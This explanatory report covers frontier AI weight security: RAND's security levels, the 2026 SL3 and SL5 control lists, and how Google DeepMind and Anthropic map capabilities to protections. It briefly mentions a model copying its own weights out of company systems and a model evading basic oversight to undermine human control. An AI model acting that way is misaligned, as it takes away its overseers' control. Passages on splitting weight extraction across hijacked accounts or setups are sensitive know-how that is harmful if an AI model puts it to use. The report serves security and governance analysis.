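The limit also has to cover everyone's combined output, as two of RAND's examples for SL3 show, perhaps unintentionally. One is a total limit of less than 1 percent of the weights per year, which is under 20 gigabytes for a 2-terabyte model. The other is a quota of 1 gigabyte per month for each of up to 50 researchers. Attackers who took over all 50 accounts could extract 600 gigabytes in a year.

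A strict limit also constrains legitimate use, because ordinary answers count toward it. If a token of text takes about four bytes, the SL4 limit of 3 kilobytes per second allows about 800 tokens per second. That is enough for 16 people to receive answers at once at 50 tokens per second each, but a popular chatbot has to serve far more.

The developer could get around this by running many protected setups, each with its own copy of the weights, since RAND seems to apply the limit to each setup separately. But an attacker who broke into 100 of them could take a different piece of the weights from each and have the full 2 terabytes in about ten weeks. The limit is therefore most useful if breaking into one setup doesn't make it much easier to break into the rest.

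This may be part of why the experts argued so heatedly about output limits. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and would hardly affect legitimate use, while others thought they were ineffective and would seriously harm it. Either group could be right, depending on how many people the model serves and how the developer divides its servers.

### SL5: isolation, or a device that doesn't exist yet

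At SL5 the developer does its training, and at least some of its research, on a network with no connection to the outside world. Researchers who need the weights must go to the machines in person, and nobody may work on the machines alone. Taking any data out is rare and requires approval from several people. No more than 50 gigabytes may leave per month, including data on drives and paper.

That is 600 gigabytes per year, which for a 2-terabyte model is six times the SL4 limit in the example above. SL5 is still at least as strict as SL4, because the SL4 limit on network connections also applies at SL5. The SL5 figure also covers data that people physically remove.

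A completely isolated network can't answer requests from the public. In 2024, RAND did not think off-the-shelf products and standard methods could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. A developer could therefore get much closer to SL5 with a model it keeps for internal research than with one it sells.

For models in use, RAND proposes a new device based on the hardware security module (HSM). An ordinary HSM is a tamper-resistant box that stores a cryptographic key and uses it on request without revealing it. The AI version would store the weights, run the model, and allow limited fine-tuning, but its hardware would have no way to output the weights. RAND thinks this would be far more robust than its other suggestions, since even the developer's staff couldn't get the weights out.

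Many questions about how to build the device remain open. A large model runs on many chips that have to exchange data quickly, so the devices would need fast connections that an attacker couldn't exploit. The developer would also want to copy the weights to new devices when demand rises, and any way of doing that is another possible route for theft. The device also wouldn't stop customers from misusing the model through the API or training another model to imitate its answers.

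Other SL5 measures resemble those used to protect state secrets. Armed guards protect the building, and staff inspect the equipment about once a week for drill holes, replaced cables and hidden devices. Executives and others with sensitive access get personal protection to make them harder to threaten. If someone loses an encryption key, the data are gone for good, because a recovery system would give attackers another way in. Staff must follow security rules even during an outage, when plugging in an outside device would restore service sooner.

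The experts disagreed about whether all these measures are necessary or sufficient. At one extreme, some thought that the SL3 benchmark would already stop every attacker, which would make most of the extra measures at SL4 and SL5 a waste of money. At the other, some claimed that no system could ever be a significant hurdle to an OC5 operation, in which case a developer could follow the whole SL5 list and still not reach the SL5 goal. RAND's list is a compromise between these views. No public evidence could settle the disagreement, because nobody has built such a system and tested it against a state.

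### Following the list and reaching the goal

When a developer says it is at SL3, it could mean that it has implemented the SL3 benchmark or that it could probably stop an OC3 attack. An auditor can check the first claim item by item. The second is a prediction, which outside testers can make more or less believable but can't prove. A developer might also be able to stop such an attack without following RAND's benchmark, or follow every item and still have a serious weakness that isn't on the list.

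RAND says that its benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and should inform a security team's decisions without replacing them. The benchmarks borrow measures from official standards. SL3, for example, includes those that the US government expects of contractors who handle certain sensitive but unclassified information. But RAND does not include a procedure for certifying that a company has taken these measures. A separate RAND report outlines possible compliance models, including government-enforced standards for high-risk developers and an industry group that certifies its members.

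RAND uses fixed lists of requirements, but some security frameworks are more flexible. The Cybersecurity Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), for example, guides each organization in setting its own requirements. This suits organizations with very different systems, but a company can follow the framework faithfully and still be insecure because it underestimated its attackers at the start. Two companies using the same framework can also have very different ideas of what good security is.

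Other frameworks are more prescriptive. RAND's examples are ISA/IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems, and FIPS 140-3, a US standard for cryptographic modules. These can be more specific because the systems they cover have more in common. However, a company following them may concentrate on the required items and neglect a danger specific to its own systems.

RAND chose an approach closer to the prescriptive one, mainly because a stolen frontier model could harm people outside the company. A company can reasonably decide how much protection to buy when a theft would hurt only itself, but when outsiders could be harmed, they need some way to tell whether its idea of adequate security is reasonable. A shared list gives them a starting point, though they may accept good reasons for departing from it. The list probably works best at SL1 to SL3, where experts mostly agree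 about what belongs on it. It is harder to justify at SL4 and SL5, where it could make developers spend heavily on measures that many experts doubt. More detailed control lists for SL3 and SL5 followed in 2026.

### How long the higher levels would take

RAND listed several urgent measures that frontier developers had not yet fully implemented in 2024, and thought most were feasible within about a year if companies prioritized them. These measures include keeping all copies of the weights in a few controlled places, giving fewer people access, hardening the interfaces and starting insider threat programs. RAND did not estimate how long each level would take to reach, but most of the measures are in the SL3 benchmark, so a determined company could perhaps get much of the way to SL3 in a year. One exception is confidential computing, which belongs to SL4 and was harder in RAND's view.

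Protection against the most capable attackers would take much longer. RAND gave five years as an example of the time needed to develop and deploy the critical measures, and thought companies might not do this without outside encouragement. It considered SL5 impossible in 2024 and thought reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

RAND generally recommends finishing one level before investing in the next, because costs rise steeply and an expensive measure is of little use if attackers can get around it through a basic weakness. But it advises developers that need to move up several levels within a few years to start slow projects, such as redesigning data centers, while they are still completing the lower levels.

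## Turning levels into control lists: the SL3 and SL5 standards

Some of the measures in RAND's 2024 benchmarks are exact, such as the deadlines for security updates. Others are open to interpretation, so a company and its auditor could disagree about whether the company has hardened its interfaces enough. In 2026 RAND published a more detailed list of controls for SL3, and a separate group, the SL5 Task Force, published a first draft of one for SL5.

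A control is a single required safeguard. It is auditable if someone can gather evidence that it is in place and working. "Two authorized people must approve every copy of the weights" is auditable, unlike "Guard the weights carefully", because an auditor can read the company's policy, search the logs for copies with only one approval, and ask an engineer to try making a copy alone.

### The catalog behind both lists

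Both lists draw on SP 800-53, NIST's catalog of security and privacy controls. The catalog contains roughly a thousand controls, counting optional additions called enhancements, in 20 families such as access control and personnel security. AC-3(2), for example, is the second enhancement of the third control in the access control family. Many controls contain blanks for each organization to fill in. AC-3(2) requires two people to approve certain actions, and the organization decides which actions.

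Organizations start from a baseline, a ready-made set of controls that depends on whether a breach of the system would do low, moderate or high damage. An overlay then adapts the baseline to a particular kind of system by adding controls, filling in blanks and explaining how the general rules apply. NIST (2026) is drafting its own overlays for AI, and its outline for predictive AI assumes that the organization has already implemented the moderate baseline. An overlay can therefore be short even if the full set of requirements is long.

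Thiergart and colleagues chose this format for SL5 because high-security organizations already use the catalog, and an overlay shows them only what is new. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* (2026) points out that US federal rules already require contractors to implement SP 800-53, so many auditors know it well. That familiarity helps less with the AI-specific parts, because NIST wrote the catalog for information systems in general. A rule about which programs may access a model's weights, for example, has to come from the overlay.

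### SL3: 262 controls against 31 attacks

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published on August 25, 2026, adapts 262 controls from the catalog to protect weights against organized cybercrime and insiders. The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND intends developers to introduce the controls in stages and thinks they can do so within six to 12 months.

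The figure of 31 is higher than RAND's 2024 report implies. Nine of that report's 38 vectors score only 1 for OC3 attackers, so an SL3 system would have to address at most 29 under the 2024 rule. A cutoff of "high feasibility" should leave even fewer. RAND has therefore probably changed the list of vectors or their scores, and a developer that built its defenses around the 2024 table should check them against the new one.

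With 262 controls and 31 vectors, there is an average of more than eight controls per vector. The number that help against each vector is probably higher, because one control can help against several attacks. For example, another RAND list, which covers AI systems more broadly, includes a control that requires encrypting the weights and restricting access to authorized staff, and links it to model theft, model extraction and supply chain attacks. A developer that skips one control may therefore weaken its defenses against several attacks.

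The overlap also makes the share of completed controls a poor measure of progress. A company could complete 250 of the 262 controls, more than 95 percent, and still be largely unprotected against one of the two kinds of attacker SL3 is meant to stop if the missing 12 made up most of its insider threat program.

How long the work takes will depend on where a company starts. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary on the security of companies' internal models, puts frontier AI companies broadly at SL3 already. If that is right, they should need much less than a year. But this is one commentator's judgment, and the commentary also lists several security lapses at these companies. An outside auditor can at least check the claim against the new list.

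SL4 seems to have no comparable control list. A developer that wants to go beyond SL3 can use RAND's 2024 benchmark for SL4, but must turn the measures into controls itself. It could also aim straight for SL5, which is meant to withstand stronger attackers, although this would be an expensive way to stop a standard state operation.

### SL5: starting with what takes longest

The SL5 Task Force began work in March 2025 as a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit. Its participants include security staff from frontier developers, former government officials and data center operators. It thanks OpenAI's chief information security officer (CISO) and Anthropic's deputy CISO, among others, for contributing, but says this does not imply they endorse everything in the document.

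Thiergart and colleagues first issued the SL5 Standard in March 2026 and updated it on June 4. The current edition has 43 controls in 10 families. SL5 is the more demanding level, but its list is about a sixth as long as RAND's SL3 list because the draft covers only work that developers must plan years ahead. It assumes that they will also implement most of the controls in existing high-security baselines.

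The main baseline is Impact Level 6 (IL6). *SL5 Control Catalog*, an online prototype, explains that the US Defense Department uses IL6 for cloud providers that handle information classified as secret. IL6 combines several older sets of requirements and specifies which take precedence when they conflict. Thiergart and colleagues plan to map SL5 to IL6 in later versions. For now, a developer that wants the complete list of SL5 requirements has to work out much of it itself.

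The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It began with facilities, hardware and staff because companies can't add these quickly.

The buildings follow US government rules for rooms that hold highly sensitive intelligence. Any system with network access to protected information must be in a Red Zone, an enclosed area with continuous walls, floor and ceiling. A Red Zone can have windows only if safety codes require them. Visitors enter through a pair of interlocking doors that let in one person at a time. Builders must install as much of the shielding against radio emissions as they can during construction. Servers that process the protected models also need shielded racks that weaken emissions by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power.

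The chips also take years. The standard calls for AI chips that can keep data safe even if an attacker controls the computer they are plugged into. Chip makers have to build in these features before they finalize a design, so developers need to ask for them early. Thiergart and colleagues cite Nvidia's Blackwell chips as an example of how current chips fall short. Blackwell's memory protection depends partly on the computer's main processor, and the threat models for commercial chips exclude physical attacks.

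The standard sorts staff into five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5. Ordinary employees with access to company systems are at SenL-1, and the custodians of the weights are at SenL-5. Two custodians must be present whenever anyone is in a Red Zone, so a company needs time to vet enough of them.

Once all of this is ready, the task force wants a developer to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives a target of three to six months. Neither figure includes the time needed to prepare. Under the six-month target, a developer that wanted to be at SL5 by the end of 2028 would need to make the decision and have its buildings, chips and custodians in place by the middle of that year, little more than two years after the first draft came out.

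Even this may be too late for the standard's main purpose. Thiergart and colleagues expect the first users to be developers approaching fully automated AI research, and they cite OpenAI's expectation of having automated researchers by 2028. The institute thinks SL5 will probably arrive after automated research unless there is a change of course.

### Three controls in detail

The SL5 Standard divides a developer's isolated network into two parts. Systems that need direct access to the weights run in Weight Enclaves, which have only a narrow connection to the rest of the network, where other research happens. The three controls below apply to covered models, the standard's term for models that need SL5 protection.

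| Control | NIST's general requirement | What the SL5 Standard adds |
|---|---|---|
| AC-3(2): dual authorization | Two authorized people must approve certain commands or actions, which the organization lists. | The list should concentrate on operations involving covered models and their encryption keys. At least one of the two people must be a SenL-5 custodian for any operation on weights. Technical measures, such as splitting a key between two people, must enforce the rule. |
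| CM-7(5): authorized software | The organization lists the programs that may run, blocks all others, and reviews the list at an interval it chooses. | Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run in a Weight Enclave, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. Unreviewed experiments may run elsewhere on the network, in confined environments. |
| PE-2(3): unescorted access | Only people with a clearance, formal authorization or need for access may enter the facility alone. | Visitors to a Red Zone need SenL-5 clearance to enter without an escort, and two authorized people must be present at all times. A SenL-5 holder must escort everyone else, including vendors and SenL-4 staff, and log what they do. |

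These controls are much more specific than "protect the weights from insiders," but they leave some important details unspecified. For authorized software, the standard doesn't set how often a company must review its list of approved programs, so one company could do it weekly and another every two years. For dual authorization, a company could leave a risky command off its list of commands that need two people's approval and still technically comply.

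The draft SL5 Standard also lets a company approve its own buildings. In US intelligence facilities, a government official decides whether a room meets the rules. The standard gives this job to the company's chief security officer or a site security manager. An outsider could also audit the rooms, but the draft's construction rules alone don't guarantee an independent audit.

### From one attack to its controls

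RAND's 2024 report scores bribery at 5 for the most capable states. The SL5 Standard has no single control against a foreign agent bribing an employee for a copy of the weights, but several of its controls make this harder.

Under PS-2, the company assigns an employee's job a sensitivity level. PS-3 requires her to fill in a long disclosure form modeled on the one used for US security clearances. For the two highest levels, the company also interviews people who know her. As she moves up the levels, she may have to report foreign contacts under PS-6, and later her travel as well. PM-12 requires an insider threat program that monitors her more closely as her access increases and can lead to her account being suspended. If she takes a bribe anyway, AC-3(2) stops her from copying the weights by herself.

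An example Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris can be used to estimate the effect of that last control. In it, 50 people can read the weights and each has a 2 percent chance of leaking them. The chance that at least one of them is willing is about 64 percent, and the chance that at least two are is about 26 percent. Requiring two people cuts the risk by more than half, but 26 percent would still be alarming.

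The two also have to be able to act together. NIST suggests that organizations consider rotating these duties to make collusion harder. If the company picked two of the 50 at random for each operation, a particular pair would come up once in 1,225 operations on average. This is a good reason to rotate, but the calculation assumes that employees decide independently, and an agent who has already bribed one custodian might ask her to recruit the other.

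The SL5 rules are less strict than RAND's earlier ones in at least one respect. PS-3 requires companies to rescreen SenL-5 staff, their most trusted people, every 13 months, while RAND's 2024 benchmark called for extensive screening every six months at SL3. Continuous monitoring may make up some of the difference.

### A standard that doesn't choose its models

Neither the SL3 nor the SL5 list depends on deciding which models are dangerous enough to need it. RAND could base its SL3 controls on how criminals and insiders steal weights, which is much the same whatever the model can do. RAND calls its 2026 framework for algorithmic insights "descriptive rather than prescriptive," meaning it explains what an organization would need to do if it wanted a certain level of protection.

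Under the SL5 Standard, the developer decides which models are covered. Covered models are frontier models that pass capability thresholds "designated by the organization as requiring SL5 protection." The standard also extends to some of the developer's other critical assets.

This lets developers use the same controls even if they disagree about risk, and it spares the task force from revising its rules for walls and chips whenever a new model comes out. But a developer that sets the threshold too high could build a flawless Weight Enclave and still keep its most capable model outside it. Outsiders can't learn much from a claim of SL5 compliance unless they know which models it covers.

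The choice of threat still affects some requirements. For instance, Thiergart and colleagues say the facility rules a developer needs depend on whether it is mainly worried about theft of weights and encryption keys or also about sabotage. Two developers could therefore both follow the standard and have quite different buildings.

### What SL5 would cost, and who would pay

Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal for a national program, gives the clearest public cost estimate. It estimates that full-scale SL5 data centers would cost tens of billions of dollars. That is at least ten times the $1 billion budget RAND assumes for a single OC5 operation, but the comparison may make SL5 security seem like worse value than it is. A large AI data center is expensive even without that security, and Nevo doesn't separate the extra cost of SL5 from the cost of the building and its chips.

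Nevo wants the White House to coordinate a two-to-three-year program covering hardware, software, personnel, facilities and shared services such as threat intelligence. The government would first study whether an SL5 data center is feasible, then fund small pilots that could run models but not train them, and finally build full-scale facilities with private partners. It would own these facilities and have them run similarly to the Energy Department's national laboratories. Every three months, US military and intelligence hackers would test important AI systems by attacking them, using zero-days and physical break-ins if necessary.

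He gives two reasons why companies won't do enough alone. A company bears only part of the harm from a theft or a hidden backdoor, so it has too little reason to pay for prevention. It also falls behind if it spends heavily on security and its competitors don't. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *AI Security Priorities* after consulting more than 20 leaders and experts, who ranked public-private security partnerships sixth among their top priorities. Nevo is a co-author of the paper. Several of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI developers, and the paper discloses that Irregular could profit from the recommendations. The economic argument is still convincing, but it doesn't show that tens of billions is the right amount to spend.

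Lost research time is harder to estimate, and there seems to be no published figure. Researchers couldn't try out code on the weights interactively, because every program would need testing and signing first. Training across several data centers might become impossible, since each Weight Enclave must stay within one facility and large transfers between enclaves must travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites could exchange training updates by drive once a day, whereas distributed training now depends on fast connections. They list the problem as an open question and ask for evidence that long-distance links could be made safe.

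They answer the complaint that isolation would ruin a developer's business by arguing that a company with automated researchers will earn more from what its models discover than from selling access to the models. This may turn out to be true, but until it does, a company that gets its revenue from customers has a strong reason to keep its best model connected to the internet.

Nevo instead responds to worries about speed by proposing to develop the tools for SL5 without requiring anyone to use them yet. He argues that having the option doesn't in itself slow AI progress. That seems right for research on secure chips, which would be useful anyway, but it is less convincing for buildings and vetted staff, because the money and engineers would have other uses.

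Whether SL5 is achievable remains disputed. Some of RAND's experts in 2024 doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation, and Thiergart and colleagues concede several gaps in their standard. They don't know whether private companies can vet staff well enough without the government records that clearance investigators can search, and they suggest that new legal powers may be necessary. They also say that nobody can yet reliably detect training data poisoned by a sophisticated attacker. The standard requires developers to screen outside data in a separate area, but the screening may miss such an attack.

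RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic, but it covers only facilities that run finished models. It claims that developers could build such a facility to SL5 today with proven technologies. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and connects them with devices that let data travel in only one direction. Engineers would prove mathematically that the most critical components behave as intended.

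This is a change from 2024, when RAND said some of the measures it recommended against the most capable states weren't yet feasible. But the facility would have limited connections, fixed software and very few visitors. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and proposes detailed design and prototyping as the next step. Nevo could still be right that no existing facility or plan can both fully use and defend a frontier model. The first SL5 data center may well be used only to run models for a government agency, not to train them.

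## Google's mapping of capability levels to RAND security levels

The control lists for SL3 and SL5 don't specify which models need that much protection, so developers must decide. Google has published the fullest set of such decisions. Its Frontier Safety Framework names several dangerous capabilities and recommends a security level for each, up to SL4 for a model that could do the work of Google's own AI researchers. Google has revised the framework three times since May 2024. It has also given itself several ways to accept a model with less protection than it recommends.

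### From Google's own scale to RAND's

Google DeepMind published version 1.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on May 17, 2024. The framework set capability thresholds, which Google calls critical capability levels (CCLs), in four areas: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity, and machine learning research and development (ML R&D).

It also contained Google's own security scale, from 0 to 4. Level 0 was ordinary industry practice. Level 1, which Google considered roughly equal to RAND's level 3, limited access to the raw weights of the most valuable models. At level 4, roughly RAND's level 5, almost nobody could access the weights, even with a colleague's approval, and the chips would use confidential computing.

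Google left the mapping between the two scales for a later version. It promised that no model would reach a CCL without appropriate security. If the security wasn't ready in time, Google would pause development or deployment, or take other steps such as more precise testing. But without a mapping, outsiders couldn't tell what security Google would consider appropriate.

In February 2025, Google DeepMind dropped its own security scale and recommended RAND's levels directly in version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). It recommended SL2 for the misuse thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks, and SL3 and SL4 for the two ML R&D thresholds. In a blog post about the change, *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind explains that mapping capability thresholds to security levels helps identify where developers most need strong protection.

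SL2 looks low compared with version 1.0, where the first step above ordinary practice was close to RAND's level 3. But the comparison is loose, because version 1.0 didn't assign a security level to any capability, and Google took that version's RAND equivalents from an earlier working paper.

Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. It kept the existing levels and added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which it assigned to SL2. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote that Google had sharpened its thresholds to identify the most critical threats.

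One of these changes may delay stronger security. In version 2.0, the lower ML R&D threshold covered a model that could substantially speed up AI progress or had already done so, and Google gave doubling the 2020–2024 pace as an example. In version 3.0, the threshold covers only a model that has already had this effect, and Google gives no example figure. A model could therefore be able to speed up research for some time before it met the threshold for SL3, and someone could steal it in the meantime. Google partly guards against this with alert thresholds, which should flag a model before it reaches a CCL.

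### The current mapping

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 17, 2026) raised the three misuse thresholds from SL2 to Security Level 2+, a new level of Google's own. The table uses the version 3.1 definitions, some of which differ from those in version 2.0. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear.

| Threshold | What the model does | 2.0 (Feb. 2025) | 3.0 (Sept. 2025) | 3.1 (Apr. 2026) |
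|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift level 1 | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm from CBRN threats | SL2 | SL2 | 2+ |
| Cyber uplift level 1 | Helps with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add severe expected harm | SL2 | SL2 | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation level 1 (exploratory) | Can systematically change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, adding severe expected harm | Not covered | SL2 | 2+ |
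| ML R&D acceleration level 1 | Has substantially sped up AI progress compared with historical rates | SL3 | SL3 | SL3 |
| ML R&D automation level 1 | Can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at about the same cost | SL4 | SL4 | SL4 |

Google says it chose these levels by weighing the harm a thief could do with the weights, who is likely to try to steal them, and how much the security would hinder innovation. It adds that security for the ML R&D thresholds also protects against a model copying itself out of the company's systems.

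Google doesn't recommend SL5 for any capability level. The SL5 Task Force expects the first users of its standard to be developers approaching fully automated AI research, which is close to Google's highest threshold. The two groups therefore recommend different protection for similar models. A developer that followed Google's mapping would aim to stop most standard state operations, but not the highest-priority ones.

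Version 3.1 also introduced tracked capability levels (TCLs), for capabilities that could lead to significant but not severe harm. One covers a less severe version of the CBRN threat, and the other covers a model that understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out the model undermining human control. Google doesn't recommend a security level for either. The acceptance rule for the CBRN TCL refers to a recommended level "stated below," but the document doesn't include one, so Google would have to judge what protection is adequate.

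Version 3.1 was still the latest on Google's list of versions in July 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses Argon, Google's newest model, against both CCLs and TCLs. The blogger Zvi writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google could not rule out that the model had reached various thresholds. If these include any of the misuse CCLs, Google recommends SL2+ for Argon. SL3 probably doesn't apply yet, since Google DeepMind found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although some parts of the work are becoming automated.

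### What Security Level 2+ adds

Level 2+ starts from RAND's SL2 and adds measures against insiders and against well-resourced outsiders who don't work for a state. Google DeepMind gives these examples:

- dedicated insider risk teams
- background checks and identity verification for staff with sensitive access
- reviews of training data for signs of tampering
- a rule that software must process untrusted inputs in a sandbox, an environment isolated from other systems
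- simulated attacks in the style of well-resourced groups
- active searches for intruders, with staff ready to respond at all hours

RAND's SL2 benchmark already calls for some of this, including having security staff on call at all hours and an outside firm try to break in. The bigger change is the attention to insiders, whom SL2 leaves out.

A developer could protect against insiders by moving up to SL3, but that would cost much more, and the limits on direct access to the weights would slow research. Level 2+ offers some of that protection without most of the disruption.

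This is probably why Google wanted an intermediate level, but Google doesn't make this argument. Its list of changes gives only the aim of protecting against non-state actors and insiders. The reasons beside each misuse threshold are almost the same as in version 3.0, where Google used them to justify SL2.

Level 2+ addresses much the same attackers as RAND's OC3, the category that SL3 is supposed to stop, but with fewer protections. Google reserves for level 3 the measures that prevent one person from accessing the weights alone, harden the infrastructure, and stop data from leaving. At 2+, a researcher who has passed her background check may still be able to copy the weights by herself. The insider risk team might notice something beforehand, but dishonest employees often give no warning.

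Level 2+ is also harder to verify than RAND's levels. Google says the added measures "may include, for example" the six above, so none of them is compulsory. It also says they are designed to address certain attackers, but doesn't claim that the system will probably stop those attackers. Two developers could both claim level 2+ after taking different measures, though neither could claim more than SL2 on RAND's ladder on that basis.

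### Goals without the benchmarks

Google adopts the goals and principles of RAND's levels but not the benchmark systems. A model at Google's level 3 should have security "generally aligned" with SL3. This doesn't commit Google to RAND's two independent security layers or its two-day deadline for critical updates.

There is a decent case for leaving out RAND's benchmarks. RAND says they are not a compliance regime, and Google expects the best measures to change as research advances. Google also designs its own AI chips and runs its own data centers, so it may be able to stop the same attackers by other means. But without the benchmarks, outsiders have no list of security measures to check and must rely on Google's prediction about which attackers it could stop. Google tests its defenses by having people try to break in, but the framework doesn't commit it to publishing the results.

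Google also says it may not choose the specific measures until a model reaches a threshold. Waiting could work for measures a company can introduce quickly, such as background checks. It is riskier for level 4, which may require Google to isolate the weights and strengthen its data centers. These changes can take years, and until Google finished them, the model would lack the level 4 protection it needed.

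In version 1.0, Google addressed this problem by promising to put work on hold or take other steps. In version 2.0, it said only that its response "may involve" a hold. The passages on response plans in versions 3.0 and 3.1 don't mention a hold. Google instead lists conditions under which it considers a model acceptable for further development or deployment.

### Recommendations for the whole field

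Google describes its levels as the minimum that the whole frontier AI field should apply, and says they will be "of limited social utility" if only some developers apply them. In version 2.0, it also warned that its own adoption of the framework might depend on what other companies did. Google removed that warning in version 3.0 but kept the argument behind it. In its blog post on version 2.0, Google DeepMind calls security a collective-action problem.

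Suppose five developers have equally dangerous models, and each faces a 10 percent chance that its weights will be stolen this year. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 percent. If one developer cuts its own risk to 1 percent, the overall chance falls to about 35 percent. If all five do, it falls to about 5 percent. Thieves might also turn from the well-protected developer to the other four, so one developer's improvement could reduce the overall risk even less.

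Google's argument is much weaker for a developer with a clear lead. If only one company has a model with the dangerous capability, cutting its risk of theft from 10 percent to 1 percent prevents nine-tenths of the expected thefts, whatever its rivals do. Some company will reach each threshold first, and its security matters a great deal until the others catch up. The argument could also become an excuse for delay if every developer waits for the others to improve their security first.

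### Other ways for a model to pass

Version 3.0 introduced explicit acceptance conditions, and Google DeepMind kept them with small changes in version 3.1. For a model that has reached a CCL, Google accepts the security of the weights if any one of these is true:

- The protection reaches the recommended level.
- Google otherwise judges the protection adequate, for example because it matches or exceeds the protection of models with similar capabilities or risks.
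- Google judges that the benefits of openly releasing the weights outweigh the risks.

Google gives the comparison with similar models only as an example, so it could find other reasons to call the protection adequate. The comparison makes some sense, because if another company has an equally dangerous model and protects it poorly, a thief can steal that one instead, and extra security at Google prevents less harm. But developers seldom know exactly how well their rivals protect their weights, and if several companies used the same rule, each could justify weak security by pointing to the others.

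Google may also lower the recommended level. Under version 2.0, it could do this if a model was not meaningfully more capable than widely available models that "have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks." Since version 3.0, the comparison has been with publicly available models that have weaker security, even if those models have already caused harm, for example by helping someone carry out an attack.

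These exceptions can only make it easier for a model to pass. If every rival moved to SL4, Google could still accept a model secured at level 2+, as long as that was the recommended level. Google says its actual security may often exceed its recommendations.

Suppose a developer that follows version 3.1 has a model that has substantially sped up AI progress, so the recommended level is SL3. The developer protects the weights at level 2+, and 30 researchers can each open the full weights alone. If it had to follow RAND's SL3 benchmark, the model would fail until the developer took away that access. Each part of Google's approach could change the result:

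| Feature | Additional facts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Goals, not benchmarks | Hired testers use a researcher's login to try to take the weights out, and monitoring stops them every time. The developer concludes that it could probably stop criminal gangs and insiders. | The model passes at level 3, and all 30 researchers keep their access. |
| Field-wide adoption | Two rivals have equally capable models at SL2 and refuse to improve their security. | Level 3 is still the recommendation, but the developer expects less benefit from it. Under version 2.0, it might have declined to follow the mapping. |
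| Comparable models | The same two rivals stay at SL2. | The model passes at 2+, because its protection exceeds theirs. |
| Open release | The developer decides that publishing the weights would do more good than harm. | The model passes the security test with no protection against copying. |

A model covered by the open-release exception must still meet Google's rules for external deployment, because publishing weights is also an external deployment. Those rules require the model's other safeguards to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. This would be hard to show for a dangerous model if anyone who downloaded it could remove those safeguards.

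The comparison with similar models seems more likely to matter in practice. A developer can use it when only one or two rivals have weak security, and outsiders would struggle to check whether the developer had judged those rivals' security correctly.

### GovAI's assessment

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026) is a review by a staff member of GovAI, an AI governance research organization, and doesn't represent its official position. The reviewer considers version 3.1 a meaningful improvement and thinks level 2+ is especially valuable now that more people recognize insiders as a serious risk to AI companies. The reviewer also praises the clearer account of how Google assesses risk, and values the tracked levels because they prompt Google to manage risks before they become severe.

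The reviewer's main criticism is that Google still relies on its own judgment with little outside accountability. Google says it will involve external experts "as needed," but doesn't say when, in what role, or with what information. The reviewer notes that Anthropic, by contrast, has said it will seek external review of its risk reports under certain conditions. The reviewer also finds two of the new definitions unclear because Google doesn't explain how significant CBRN harm differs from severe harm, or which tests would show that a model can evade oversight well enough to reach the other tracked level.

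The review also faults the new governance section, which is only three sentences long. Google says it has assigned responsibilities and procedures for escalating problems, but it doesn't say who makes which decisions, who can block a deployment, or what happens when internal teams disagree. This matters for weight security because the exceptions depend on Google's own assessments. For example, the framework doesn't specify who would decide if a security chief and the head of a product team disagreed about whether a model's protection is "adequate."

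The review slightly overstates Google's position when it describes level 2+ as a higher standard that Google "commits to," since Google recommends the level and can accept a model without it. The change still has some value because Google would now have to rely on one of its exceptions to accept a misuse-capable model at plain SL2, which met the recommendation under version 3.0.

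## How Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers state their security requirements

Google recommends RAND levels, but most other large developers state their requirements differently. Anthropic's main security standard lists the attackers it is supposed to stop. OpenAI lists practices that its staff must follow. Some companies promise a result, such as preventing exfiltration, without naming an attacker or a specific measure. A list of attackers shows outsiders what the developer is aiming for, and a list of controls gives an auditor something to check.

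### Anthropic's list of attackers

Anthropic calls its groups of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), each level has a deployment standard, which covers misuse of the model, and a security standard, which covers theft. ASL-2 security should "likely thwart most opportunistic attackers," which is very close to RAND's wording for SL2. For ASL-3, Anthropic must be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights," and it explains which attackers it means:

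| Attacker | Covered by ASL-3? |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers, organized cybercrime groups, terrorist organizations and corporate espionage teams | Yes |
| State programs that use broad, untargeted techniques | Yes |
| State programs that target Anthropic specifically, for example with new methods of attack or by compromising an insider | No |
| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing that can build new attacks from zero-days | No |
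| Employees who can't get into systems that process the weights | Yes |
| Employees who have access to those systems or can request it | No |

An early version of the policy also required that states be unable to steal ASL-3 weights without significant expense. Version 2.2 drops this requirement for any state that specifically targets Anthropic. Anthropic leaves out the strongest outside attackers because further testing should confirm that the model wouldn't add much to the harm they can already do. The list of attackers the policy covers therefore depends partly on what the model can do.

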